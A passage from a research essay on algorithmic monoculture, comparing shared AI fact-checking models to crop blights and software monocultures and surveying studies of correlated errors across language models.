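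Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm without any shock. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm ranks candidates more accurately, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

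If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If they use separate human evaluators, the second firm often gets its own evaluator's first choice, because the two evaluators may disagree about who is best. A separate evaluator can also find a good candidate whom the shared ranking placed too low. Yet if the algorithm is accurate enough, each firm does better by switching to it, whatever its rival does. The switch improves the firm's own choice, and part of the harm falls on the rival, which has worse candidates left to choose from when it hires second. Under fairly general conditions, at some level of accuracy both firms choose the algorithm and both end up worse off than with their human evaluators.

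The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked examples are small. With three candidates and two firms, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4% in one case. With four candidates and three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans, everyone gains from sharing it, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect. They therefore conclude that harm is possible but not inevitable.

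They left open how large the loss could get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) gives a limit in a more general version of the model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. When each firm chooses its advice selfishly, the people hired are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible arrangement. The paper describes monoculture as "not that bad", although losing half would still be serious. The guarantee requires every source to be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If there is no limit on how far a source can violate this condition, the loss can also grow without limit. An owner who steers a model's answers on one subject could break the condition there, even if the model remained very accurate overall.

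Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, also study how applicants fare in a market with many firms and a fixed number of jobs. If all firms share one estimate of each applicant, anyone who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them and can take their favourite job. If firms judge independently, an applicant may get only one offer, from a firm that isn't their favourite. The same number of people are hired either way, so applicants are better off on average under monoculture. But some strong applicants do worse, because one bad estimate gets them rejected everywhere. Firms also hire weaker applicants under monoculture, because a shared estimate leads to the same mistakes however many firms there are, whereas with many independent firms and well-behaved errors, nearly everyone hired is among the best applicants.

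### Which assumptions carry over to fact-checking

Readers who rely on the same model share its errors, as do firms that use the same hiring algorithm, but readers don't compete for anything scarce. A firm that hires the best candidate takes that person away from its rivals, while a reader who learns the truth about a rumour doesn't stop anyone else from learning it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result therefore can't show that readers lose by sharing an accurate model. It fits journalists or researchers better, since they compete to find what others have missed.

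Readers can still make one another worse off in a similar way when they compare answers. Suppose three friends use independent sources that are each right 90% of the time. Their majority answer is right 97.2% of the time. If one of them switches to a model that is right 95% of the time, the majority improves to 98.1%. If another switches to the same model, those two always decide the vote, so the majority is right only 95% of the time. Both friends who switched have a better source than before, but the group is right less often than when it started. This differs slightly from the firms' problem, because a friend who cared only about the group's final answer would not make the second switch. But people usually judge a source by how well it serves them and seldom know what their friends have consulted.

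The benefit to applicants that Peng and Garg describe doesn't carry over either, because it depends on a fixed number of jobs. If a firm wrongly rejects one applicant, another gets the place. Beliefs have no such limit, since everyone can be right or wrong about a claim at once. The nearest equivalent to an applicant may be a person whom a false rumour accuses of a crime. With separate sources, 100,000 people believe each such rumour. With the shared model, everyone believes the rumours about one in ten of the accused, and nobody believes the rest.

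A more useful parallel is their finding that applicants who apply to many firms gain an advantage when the firms judge independently, but not when all firms share an estimate. Someone who wants support for a false belief can similarly ask many sources. If they ask three independent models that are each right 90% of the time, there is a 27% chance that at least one will support the belief. With one consistent shared model, the chance is 10% however often they ask. Having several sources therefore makes it easier both to test an answer and to find support for a false one.

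### When a better shared source wins

A more accurate shared model is clearly better when mistakes mainly hurt the people who make them and nobody would have compared answers anyway. Much everyday fact-checking may be like this. Most of the posts that people doubted on X never received a Community Note, and other users seldom respond to Grok's replies, so independent sources often wouldn't have led to corrections.

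The case for using one model is also stronger when the alternatives were never very independent. If 11 websites all rewrite the same news agency's report, replacing them with one model gives up much less than replacing 11 independent sources would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine AI models was worth only about two independent votes, and that the best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better on each of three language tests. But the best model was not the same on every test, so a platform that has to pick one in advance for every kind of question may not pick the right one.

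Speed of correction can matter as much as accuracy. If users stay wrong for ten days with separate sources but one day with a shared model, the shared model causes a tenth as many days of mistaken belief at the same accuracy. Quick correction requires somebody who doesn't rely on the model to notice the error, and the correction has to reach people who have already read the wrong answer. A correction the next morning would help someone who believed a false story about a celebrity, but it would be too late if a bank had already failed or a vote had already taken place.

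## What do crop diseases and software failures show about uniform systems?

The worry about monocultures comes from farming, and computer security researchers later applied it to networks in which nearly every machine runs the same software. Both fields have long experience with weaknesses shared by a whole population. Some of that experience supports the worry about having one AI model answer by default for a whole platform, but it also shows that variety can fail to protect a population.

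### The Irish potato blight

*Phytophthora infestans*, a fungus-like organism that rots potatoes, reached Ireland in the autumn of 1845. It destroyed about a third of that year's crop and nearly all of the next year's, according to Ó Gráda, in *Ireland's Great Famine*. The disease eased for a season, then ruined most of the 1848 harvest too. About a million people, one in eight of the population, died.

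A high-yielding potato called the Lumper dominated in Ireland by the 1840s, especially in the west, but farmers also grew many other varieties, and all the commonly sown ones succumbed to the blight, as Ó Gráda points out in *The Lumper Potato and the Famine*. The popular explanation that the Irish planted only one variety, which the security expert Schneier (2010) gives in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, is therefore not quite right. A more even mixture of the varieties would probably have done little to save the crop, because they were all vulnerable to the blight. The pathogen was more uniform than the potatoes. *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage* (Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues, 2013) compared DNA from 11 dried leaf samples with modern strains and concluded that a single genotype had caused the 19th-century epidemic.

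The blight also struck potatoes across the rest of Europe, where it caused hardship and some deaths, but on a much smaller scale than in Ireland. The poorest third of Ireland's people ate almost nothing but potatoes, and a working man might eat four or five kilograms a day. Potatoes were already the cheapest food, so these families had nothing cheaper to switch to when the crop failed, and government relief was inadequate. Blight caused serious crop failures again in the 1860s and 1870s, but without significant excess deaths.

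The famine therefore involved both a crop that failed almost everywhere at once and millions of people who had nothing else to eat. Their dependence on one crop is fairly similar to dependence on an AI model that answers by default, because the model's mistakes are most dangerous to people who have no other source or have stopped using the ones they had.

### The 1970 corn blight

The American corn blight fits the usual story better. Producers make hybrid corn seed by crossing two lines, so they must stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which carry the pollen. From the early 1960s, seed companies saved that expense by using plants whose Texas male-sterile cytoplasm kept them from producing working pollen. Cytoplasm is the material in a cell outside its nucleus, and a seed inherits it from the mother plant, so companies could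 sell many different hybrids that all had the same cytoplasm. By 1970, an estimated 85 to 90% of American corn had it, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*.

The same cytoplasm turned out to make corn highly susceptible to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease in the United States. Researchers noticed the problem in scattered fields in 1969. The following spring, Art Hooker of the University of Illinois warned that although the hybrids varied, their cytoplasm was "essentially uniform", Shike recounts in *When the Corn Died*. By then the seed companies had produced that year's seed.

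The disease began spreading through Florida and other southeastern states in late February and reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August. The national harvest fell about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15%, short of a forecast of 4.8 billion, partly because of drought. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, put the loss at about 16%, worth some $8 billion in today's money.

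The epidemic lasted only one year. The industry had enough resistant and partly resistant seed to plant about half of the 1971 crop, and it soon went back to pulling tassels. Bauer thinks the disease was milder in 1971 mainly because a cool, dry spell from mid-July held the fungus back while the corn ripened.

Balint-Kurti and Pataky reject the textbook lesson that seed companies made a grievous mistake. They see the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful technology, and say publicly funded research then resolved it. They are partly right, because nobody knew about the weakness when breeders introduced the cytoplasm. But the loss reached about a seventh of the country's harvest because the companies chose to put that cytoplasm into nearly the whole crop.

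### How a shared weakness spreads, and what mixing does

A crop is vulnerable when its plants share a susceptibility to something that can reach them, not simply because they are uniform, according to the National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, but a fungus virtually wiped them out because they were all susceptible to it. Counting varieties can also overstate diversity, since many corn hybrids sold under different names descend from a few closely related parent lines.

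When a crop is uniform, a pathogen that can infect one plant can infect all of them, so natural selection favours the strain that does best on the most common host. Rice breeders in Asia, for example, released varieties with one gene for resistance to an insect called the brown planthopper, then others with a second and a third, and each time new populations of the insect evolved that could feed on them.

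Similar neighbours also help a disease spread. Suppose, as a simplification, that each infected plant in a uniform field would infect three others. If a farmer replaces two-thirds of the plants with a resistant variety, only one of those three will be susceptible on average. Each infection then leads to just one more, so the outbreak stops growing, which also benefits the remaining susceptible plants.

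The most striking evidence for this comes from Yunnan, China, where researchers worked with farmers to plant mixtures of rice varieties in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, with single-variety plots for comparison. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) reports that disease-susceptible varieties had 94% less severe rice blast and 89% greater yield in the mixtures than when grown alone. Total rice production did not rise by 89%, because the susceptible plants were a valuable sticky rice grown among resistant hybrids, according to Rice Today, a magazine of the International Rice Research Institute.

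Other results are less dramatic. *Cultivar mixtures increase crop yields and temporal yield stability globally* (Huang, Döring and Zhao, 2024) pooled studies of 12 crop species and found that mixtures on average reduced losses to disease and gave higher and steadier yields, although individual studies had been inconclusive. *The genetic identity of neighboring plants in intraspecific mixtures modulates disease susceptibility* (Pélissier, Ballini and colleagues, 2023) tested 201 pairs of varieties in pots, measuring the disease before it could pass from plant to plant. Mixing reduced average susceptibility by 10% and 16% in two sets of wheat, but increased it by 4% and 12% in two sets of rice. Mixing varieties therefore doesn't always make individual plants healthier, and much of the benefit in the Yunnan fields probably came from slowing the spread of disease.

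### The argument over Microsoft

In September 2003, after a summer of costly computer worms, seven security specialists warned in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that Microsoft had created a monoculture. They noted that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. A worm could spread very quickly because it "did not have to guess much about the target computers". They argued that spare computers with the same flaw offer no protection against such an attack, and proposed limiting any one operating system to half of the computers in a critical industry or a government.

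The report was controversial. Its publisher was an industry association that had spent years opposing Microsoft in competition cases, though the specialists reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). The technology writer Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the monoculture was a global security risk but found the report "strangely unsatisfactory". The security expert Marcus Ranum rejected its argument much more bluntly.

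Schneier was one of the seven, but by 2010 he saw three flaws in their argument. First, computers that run the same software still differ in their settings, networks and protection. The Storm worm infected 1 to 10 million of the more than a billion machines it might have reached, or at most about 1%. Second, two systems cost more and take more expertise to run, and one system locked down by experts can be safer than two maintained by less skilled staff. Third, two systems provide very little variety and give an attacker two sets of flaws to try.

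Whether a second system helps depends partly on what counts as failure. Suppose each system has a 5% chance of a disastrous flaw in a given year, independently of the other. If everyone uses one system, there is a 5% chance that everything fails. If half the machines use one system and half use the other, the chance that everything fails drops to 0.25%, but the chance that at least half fail rises to 9.75%. A hospital that can manage with half its computers is therefore much safer with two systems, while one that needs them all faces almost twice the risk.

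Microsoft meanwhile found an easier way to add variety. In 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would randomize where its code sat in memory. An attack that relied on finding something in a particular place might then work on one computer and fail on another running the same product. Microsoft had also begun to take security much more seriously, which Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) treats as a big change since the original debate. A dominant supplier can therefore make its product safer without losing its dominance, but customers have to rely on it to make the effort.

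### A faulty update needs no attacker

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its customers' Windows computers. The new file required 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. The program crashed the computer when it tried to read the missing one, and many computers crashed again at every restart. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

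Those machines were fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, but the damage was great because many large organisations that other people depend on had bought the same product. Market share was a poor guide to the risk. Average use may also be a poor guide to the risk from a default AI model that many people turn to at once when a war breaks out.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which stopped the failure from spreading but didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Many of them could not stay running long enough to receive a fix, so technicians had to go to each one and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike sent this type of update to everyone at once because customers wanted immediate protection against new threats. After the failure, it promised to release such updates in stages so that it could catch a bad one on a small number of machines first.

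### Separately written programs fail together

One response is to have several teams build the same system separately and use the output that most versions agree on. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

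Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 127 cases of shared failure.

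The results also show how much a majority vote would have helped. The average version failed about 700 times in a million. A majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed about 37 times in a million on average, a 19-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, it would have failed about once in a million. The students often went wrong on the same awkward cases, sometimes because of quite different mistakes, so keeping them apart was not enough to make their failures independent.

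The study used students and a single task, so its exact figures don't apply to AI models. But rival models answering questions about the same breaking news also face the same difficult cases, and their developers may share far more than a specification.

### How far the comparison holds for a default answerer

The comparison works best for deliberate attacks. An outsider who learns how to plant false material where the default model will find it can mislead that model's users everywhere. Unlike a fungus, an attacker can choose a target, and the most widely used model offers the largest reward. But that model's developer also has more at stake and usually more money to spend on defending it. Schneier's advice to put your eggs in one basket and guard it could work if the model's owner wants to guard it, but it offers no protection if the owner is the one steering the answers.

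A central model also resembles CrowdStrike's product in that one change to it can reach everyone. Crop disease has to pass from plant to plant, so putting different plants between the susceptible ones slows it. Users of a shared model get a wrong answer directly from the model, so having neighbours who use other models doesn't protect them at that moment. Those neighbours can still help later, when users repeat the answer and somebody objects.

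Releasing changes in stages would also help with a model, but less than it does with security software, because users can mistake a slightly slanted answer about an election for a fair one more easily than they can miss a computer crash. A slanted update could therefore pass through a trial on 1% of users unnoticed. Such a trial needs people who compare the new answers with the old ones and with outside evidence.

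A central model's clearest advantage over a crop is how quickly it can be corrected. Farmers had to wait until the next season to plant resistant corn, while a developer can sometimes correct a model's answer for everyone within hours. Grok incorporated the Community Note on the fake Tel Aviv airport video even faster. But a correction doesn't automatically reach people who have already read the wrong answer, just as the software fix didn't automatically reach computers that had already crashed, and most of those people have no reason to ask again.

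Crop disease is also an imperfect comparison because users can notice and dispute a false answer. This protection is weaker in private chats, and weaker still when users know little about the subject, which is often why they asked.

Variety has disadvantages for answers, as it does for crops and computers. Modern crop varieties spread because they yield more. In Kenya, for example, hybrid corn yielded 30% more than earlier types. If a platform's best model is right 97% of the time and its second model 90%, sending half of its users to the second would raise the average number of wrong answers from 3 to 6.5 in every 100. Variety would be worth that only if it prevented some quite serious shared failures. But one of Schneier's objections is weaker for AI answers. An infected computer can attack the rest of a network, whereas a wrong answer from one model doesn't damage the other models' answers,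 at least until people publish it where those models search.

A system can also benefit from variety that not everyone uses. By 1981, only 5% of American corn breeders thought genetic vulnerability was a major problem for their crop, although farmers still planted a fairly small number of lines. They relied on early warnings, steady turnover and many varieties in reserve, and expected to replace a failing variety before farmers suffered dramatic losses. For a platform with one default AI model, the reserve would be working reporters, fact-checkers, note-writers and rival models that people could turn to quickly. Seed companies kept their reserve because they expected to sell from it, but a fact-checking organisation that loses its readers to an AI model may not survive until people need it.

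## Do different AI models make different mistakes?

If a platform's default model gets a claim wrong, a rival model helps only if it gets that claim right. If each model gets 10% of claims wrong and their errors are independent, the rival gets right 90% of the claims that the default model gets wrong. If the two models always fail on the same claims, it gets none of them right.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often models with partly correlated errors are wrong together. For two equally accurate models, it becomes *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors. With *p* at 10% and *r* at 0.4, both models are wrong on 4.6% of claims, so the rival catches slightly more than half of the default model's mistakes. Several recent studies have measured correlations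 of about 0.4 between models from different companies.

### Two wrong models often give the same wrong answer

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), studied over 350 models using three datasets. Two came from leaderboards that record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice exam questions. The leaderboard run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 pairings by hand for comparison.

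For each pair of models on the leaderboards, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Leaving out correct answers matters because two good models agree most of the time by being right. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would match a third of the time, but they matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. The models' differences from the human résumé ratings were also strongly correlated.

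Models from the same company matched more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also matched more often, especially on Helm. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would match about 74% of the time on Helm, compared with 60% for two average models. The same increase in accuracy added about five points on Hugging Face.

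If a platform added a second leading model, the two would therefore be unusually likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. But they would be wrong less often than weaker models, so they could still share fewer mistakes in total.

Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

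Similar errors also make it risky to use one model to mark another's work. When Kim and colleagues did this, the judging models overrated less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one. Perplexity's agreement with Grok's verdicts on X may therefore make Grok look more accurate than it is.

When models judge whether claims are true or false, the useful measure is how often they are wrong about the same claims. Counting identical wrong answers doesn't work because each claim has only one possible wrong answer, so any two models that get it wrong must give the same one.

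### Ten models are worth about two

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to questions in a market where the price reflected their combined opinion. The questions had two possible answers each and came from a test built around common misconceptions. Each copy saw the current price and bet if it was more confident than the price implied.

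The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and one copy working alone 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Using 40 copies was no better than using five.

The researchers then compared small models from four developers, each answering separately. The correlation averaged 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At 0.40, ten forecasters carry as much information as about 2.2 independent ones, compared with 1.4 at 0.68.

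Larger and newer models show a similar pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mix of exam questions and on a harder exam. Hossain and colleagues compared how well leading models from different companies judged which of two answers was better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers numerical estimates by small models. The last column of the table shows the result of the effective-number formula for each study's correlation between different models.

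| Task | Correlation within one model or company | Correlation between different models or companies | What ten different models are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Mixed exam questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| Harder exam questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| Judging answers (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| Numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.6 |

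The first and last rows compare different models with repeated runs of one model. The middle three compare companies, and in them a rival company's model is barely more independent than another model from the same company. The best reason to add a rival's model may therefore be that a different owner controls it, which helps against capture even if the two models make many of the same unintended mistakes.

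Hossain and colleagues found much more independent errors in one combination, leading models paired with smaller ones that anyone can download, where the error correlation was only 0.07. But the smaller models were less accurate on that test, and the panels with the most independent errors did not always reach the most accurate majority decisions.

Averages over pairs of models can also hide questions that every model gets wrong. Chen gave 67 models from 21 developers a set of competition mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on 5.2% of them, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. No system that chooses among those models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so a few errors in the answer key would change it a lot.

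### Explanations and open-ended answers

When people ask several models to explain a subject, the answers could all be accurate and still leave out the same things. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 ways. They split the 1.7 million responses into nearly 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

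Their measure of diversity is *e* raised to the power of −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of claims in each group. It gives the number of equal-sized groups that would be as diverse as the real set. Four equal-sized groups score 4, but four groups with 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the claims score only about 1.2.

GPT-5 was the most diverse model, with a score of 2,621, about 16% below the 3,110 for the first 40 pages from a Google search for the topic's name. The real gap is probably larger, because the sample captured a smaller share of the variety on the web than in the models' answers. Newer models were mostly more diverse than older ones, and smaller models were more diverse than larger ones. Retrieval raised the average model's score from about 940 to 1,600.

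A web page full of false claims would raise the diversity score, so a higher score doesn't mean greater accuracy. But Wright and colleagues also found that models from different families made quite different sets of claims about the same topic. This is some of the better evidence for having several providers, at least for people who want a fuller explanation and will read more than one model's answer.

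*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models give similar answers even to requests with no single right answer. The researchers tested more than 70 models and, for 25 of them, report 50 responses to each of 100 requests. Software turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then scored how similar the lists were. Responses from different models had average similarities of 71% to 82%. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

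Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the naturally very low scores for responses to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored pairs of responses that gave different ideas in answer to the same request. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, the threshold for strong similarity. Much of the apparent similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

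Part of the original finding holds despite the objection. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and 80.5% of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer models still used a river. Neither team collected answers from people, who may also often compare time to a river.

Similarity scores are a poor way to compare fact-checks. Wright and colleagues found that two sentences had a similarity of 0.94 on one such measure, even though one called Claude Shannon the father of information theory and the other denied it.

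### Why models from different companies are alike

The most obvious cause of shared mistakes is overlapping training text. Large developers all train on much of the public web, so a falsehood that many websites repeat can reach every model, and a subject that few people have written about can be a weak spot for all of them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, lists this first among the likely reasons why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar errors when forecasting events. Wright and colleagues found a related gap for five of the eight countries they could compare. The models' claims covered English Wikipedia's content about those countries significantly better than they covered the content of Wikipedia in the local language.

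Preference training, the later stage that uses ratings of answers, may add to the similarity. Begin and colleagues compared Tulu 3, an openly documented model, before and after preference training. The correlation between runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a large one.

This experiment provides the strongest causal evidence for any of the explanations, but it concerns several runs of one model. It shows that preference training makes a model repeat its own mistakes more consistently. Two companies' models would become more alike only if their training also pushed them towards the same answers. That is plausible because the companies reward similar qualities, but the experiment didn't test it.

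Models can also learn from one another, because developers sometimes train on text from other companies' models, and the web contains more and more of this text. Jiang and colleagues suggest this and shared data sources as possible causes of the similarities they found, but they couldn't check because companies keep their training details secret. Copying or a common base model could also explain the near-duplicates from Google and Writer.

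Retrieval matters most for recent news, where the evidence is mixed. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recorded which websites ten AI search services cited. For each pair of services, it compared the lists of their 20 most-cited websites, dividing the number of websites on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.20, which corresponds to about seven shared websites out of 20. But Chinese and English services drew on largely separate parts of the web, which lowered the average. Grok and Google's AI shared eight of their ten most-cited websites.

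AI services can use the same websites but cite different pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) counts 26,266 different pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini cited between them. The four services' separate totals add up to only about 4% more, so very few pages appeared in more than one service's answers. Different pages can still repeat the same news agency report.

The services also cite different sources. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations, Grok cited X more than three times as often as Wikipedia, its next most common source, while Perplexity cited Wikipedia most. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that 67.3% of news citations by OpenAI's models went to their 20 most-cited outlets, compared with 31.9% for Google's and 28.5% for Perplexity's. A rumour that spreads mainly on X could therefore mislead Grok without misleading Perplexity.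 These differences offer much less protection when the same wrong report reaches all the main outlets.

### How much would independent models agree?

Researchers need to know how much independent models would agree before they can say that models agree too much. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that there is no neutral way to choose this baseline. Garg also worked on the leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues, so the argument is partly a criticism of his own earlier method.

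A common baseline uses only the models' accuracy, so it treats every question as equally hard. If two models are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability under this baseline that both are right or both are wrong is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which two models always get right, and 50 hard ones, on which each model separately guesses between two answers. Each model scores 75%. The formula predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 62.5 questions, including 6.25 on which both are wrong. The actual averages are 75 and 12.5. Their errors have a correlation of one third, although neither model influences the other and they share no bias.

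Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect on the figures from Helm. If 80% of wrong answers to a question go to one misleading option and 10% to each of the other two, two independent models that are both wrong will choose the same option 66% of the time, which is more than the 60% Kim and colleagues found.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tests another possible reason for shared mistakes, that models simply favour certain positions in the list of options. GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model were both wrong on 15 science questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them (67%), compared with the 31% expected from their position preferences alone. Position preferences are therefore unlikely to explain this pair's agreement, but 15 questions is a very small sample, and the test doesn't account for some wrong options being more tempting than others.

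Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the answers. They applied it to every answer option separately, so that a tempting wrong option counted as a feature of the question. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

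That doesn't prove that the models on Helm are independent. The method estimates which questions are hard from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, the correlation seemed to vanish, but it returned as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look like independence.

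They therefore leave the question open for Helm. On Hugging Face, which covers a wider range of developers, models grouped by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that some real monoculture remains there.

Spiro's forecasting study has an especially serious baseline problem. He gave the three models 568 questions about future events and measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The errors had an average correlation of 0.77. But if one forecaster always says 40% and another always says 60%, their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, because the outcome shifts both errors by the same amount. The 0.77 may therefore mostly reflect how hard the events were to predict.

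For someone checking a claim today, a second model that is wrong because the question is hard is no more help than one that learned the same falsehood as the first. In the example with hard and easy questions, the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, when its accuracy alone would suggest a quarter.

The cause of a shared error matters more when deciding what to do about it. A model trained on different text could correct a falsehood that the others learned, but it couldn't settle a claim that nobody has evidence for yet.

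### What is missing for news

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to everyday fact-checking. Four downloadable models received the same written evidence about 300 claims that fact-checkers had already investigated. The models had to decide whether the evidence for each claim supported it, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

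Using models from different companies does not guarantee different mistakes. A Qwen model from Alibaba and a Gemma model from Google both misjudged 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them (93%). The agreement was lower between the same Qwen model and a smaller Qwen model, which both misjudged 88 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 65 (74%).

Many of these mistakes came from caution. One claim was that two named men had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but didn't include the men's names, so both larger models answered that there wasn't enough information, while the smaller Qwen model accepted the claim. The instructions called for evidence of the whole claim, and the larger models followed them more strictly than the human fact-checkers had. An overcautious answer misleads a user less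 than being told that a fake video is real.

These models were also fairly small and couldn't search the web. There is still no good measurement of how often the 2026 versions of Grok, Gemini, Meta AI and ChatGPT make the same mistakes about live, disputed news. Full Fact's list of errors can't be used to calculate this rate because it leaves out the number of claims tested.

A better study would put the same new claims to every model at the same time, before anyone had published a fact-check, and score the answers once the facts were clear. Asking each model several times would separate the errors it repeats from those it makes by chance. Recording the pages each model found would show how much of the overlap in errors came from retrieval, and asking people the same questions would give some idea of which claims were hard. The correlation between models' errors could be lower than on exams,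 because the models search different places, or higher, because on the first day of a story there may be only one report to find.

### Can developers train models to fail separately?

Cohen and colleagues ask whether a developer with one body of data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. The simplest method is to divide the data and train each model on its own share. If each of three models trained on independent data has a 10% chance of getting a particular case wrong, all three will get it wrong 0.1% of the time.

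Each model then learns from less data, so it may be less accurate unless the developer collects more. Dividing the data can still be worthwhile, because under some conditions the theory guarantees that two models, each trained on half of the data, will fail together less often than one model trained on all of it and used twice.

The other method trains on all the data several times, with different random choices each time. It works when the training procedure is stable, meaning that the same random choices lead to nearly the same verdict on a case even with a fresh sample of data. Errors then come mostly from the random choices, so another run can avoid them. The probability that every run gets a case wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of runs, provided the procedure is accurate enough on that case. But stability requires a lot of extra data, and Cohen and colleagues consider dividing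 the data more practical when a developer needs only a few models.

Neither method helps with a rare group that is missing from the data, though collecting more data makes such a gap less likely. If the group accounts for one case in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none of it. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 cases and 0.7% with 5,000.

These results are proofs about systems that give yes-or-no answers, and nobody has shown that the methods work for large language models answering questions about news. Each company also wants as much good training text as it can get, and has little reason to accept a less accurate model so that its mistakes differ from a rival's.

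## Can one model's slant shift the opinion of a whole network?

Slant is harder for a fact-checker to catch than a false answer, because a model can favour one side of an argument through the facts it picks and the words it uses without stating anything false. The effect on each reader may be too small to notice. But if one model leans the same way in millions of exchanges, and people also influence one another, these small effects might add up to a large change in opinion.

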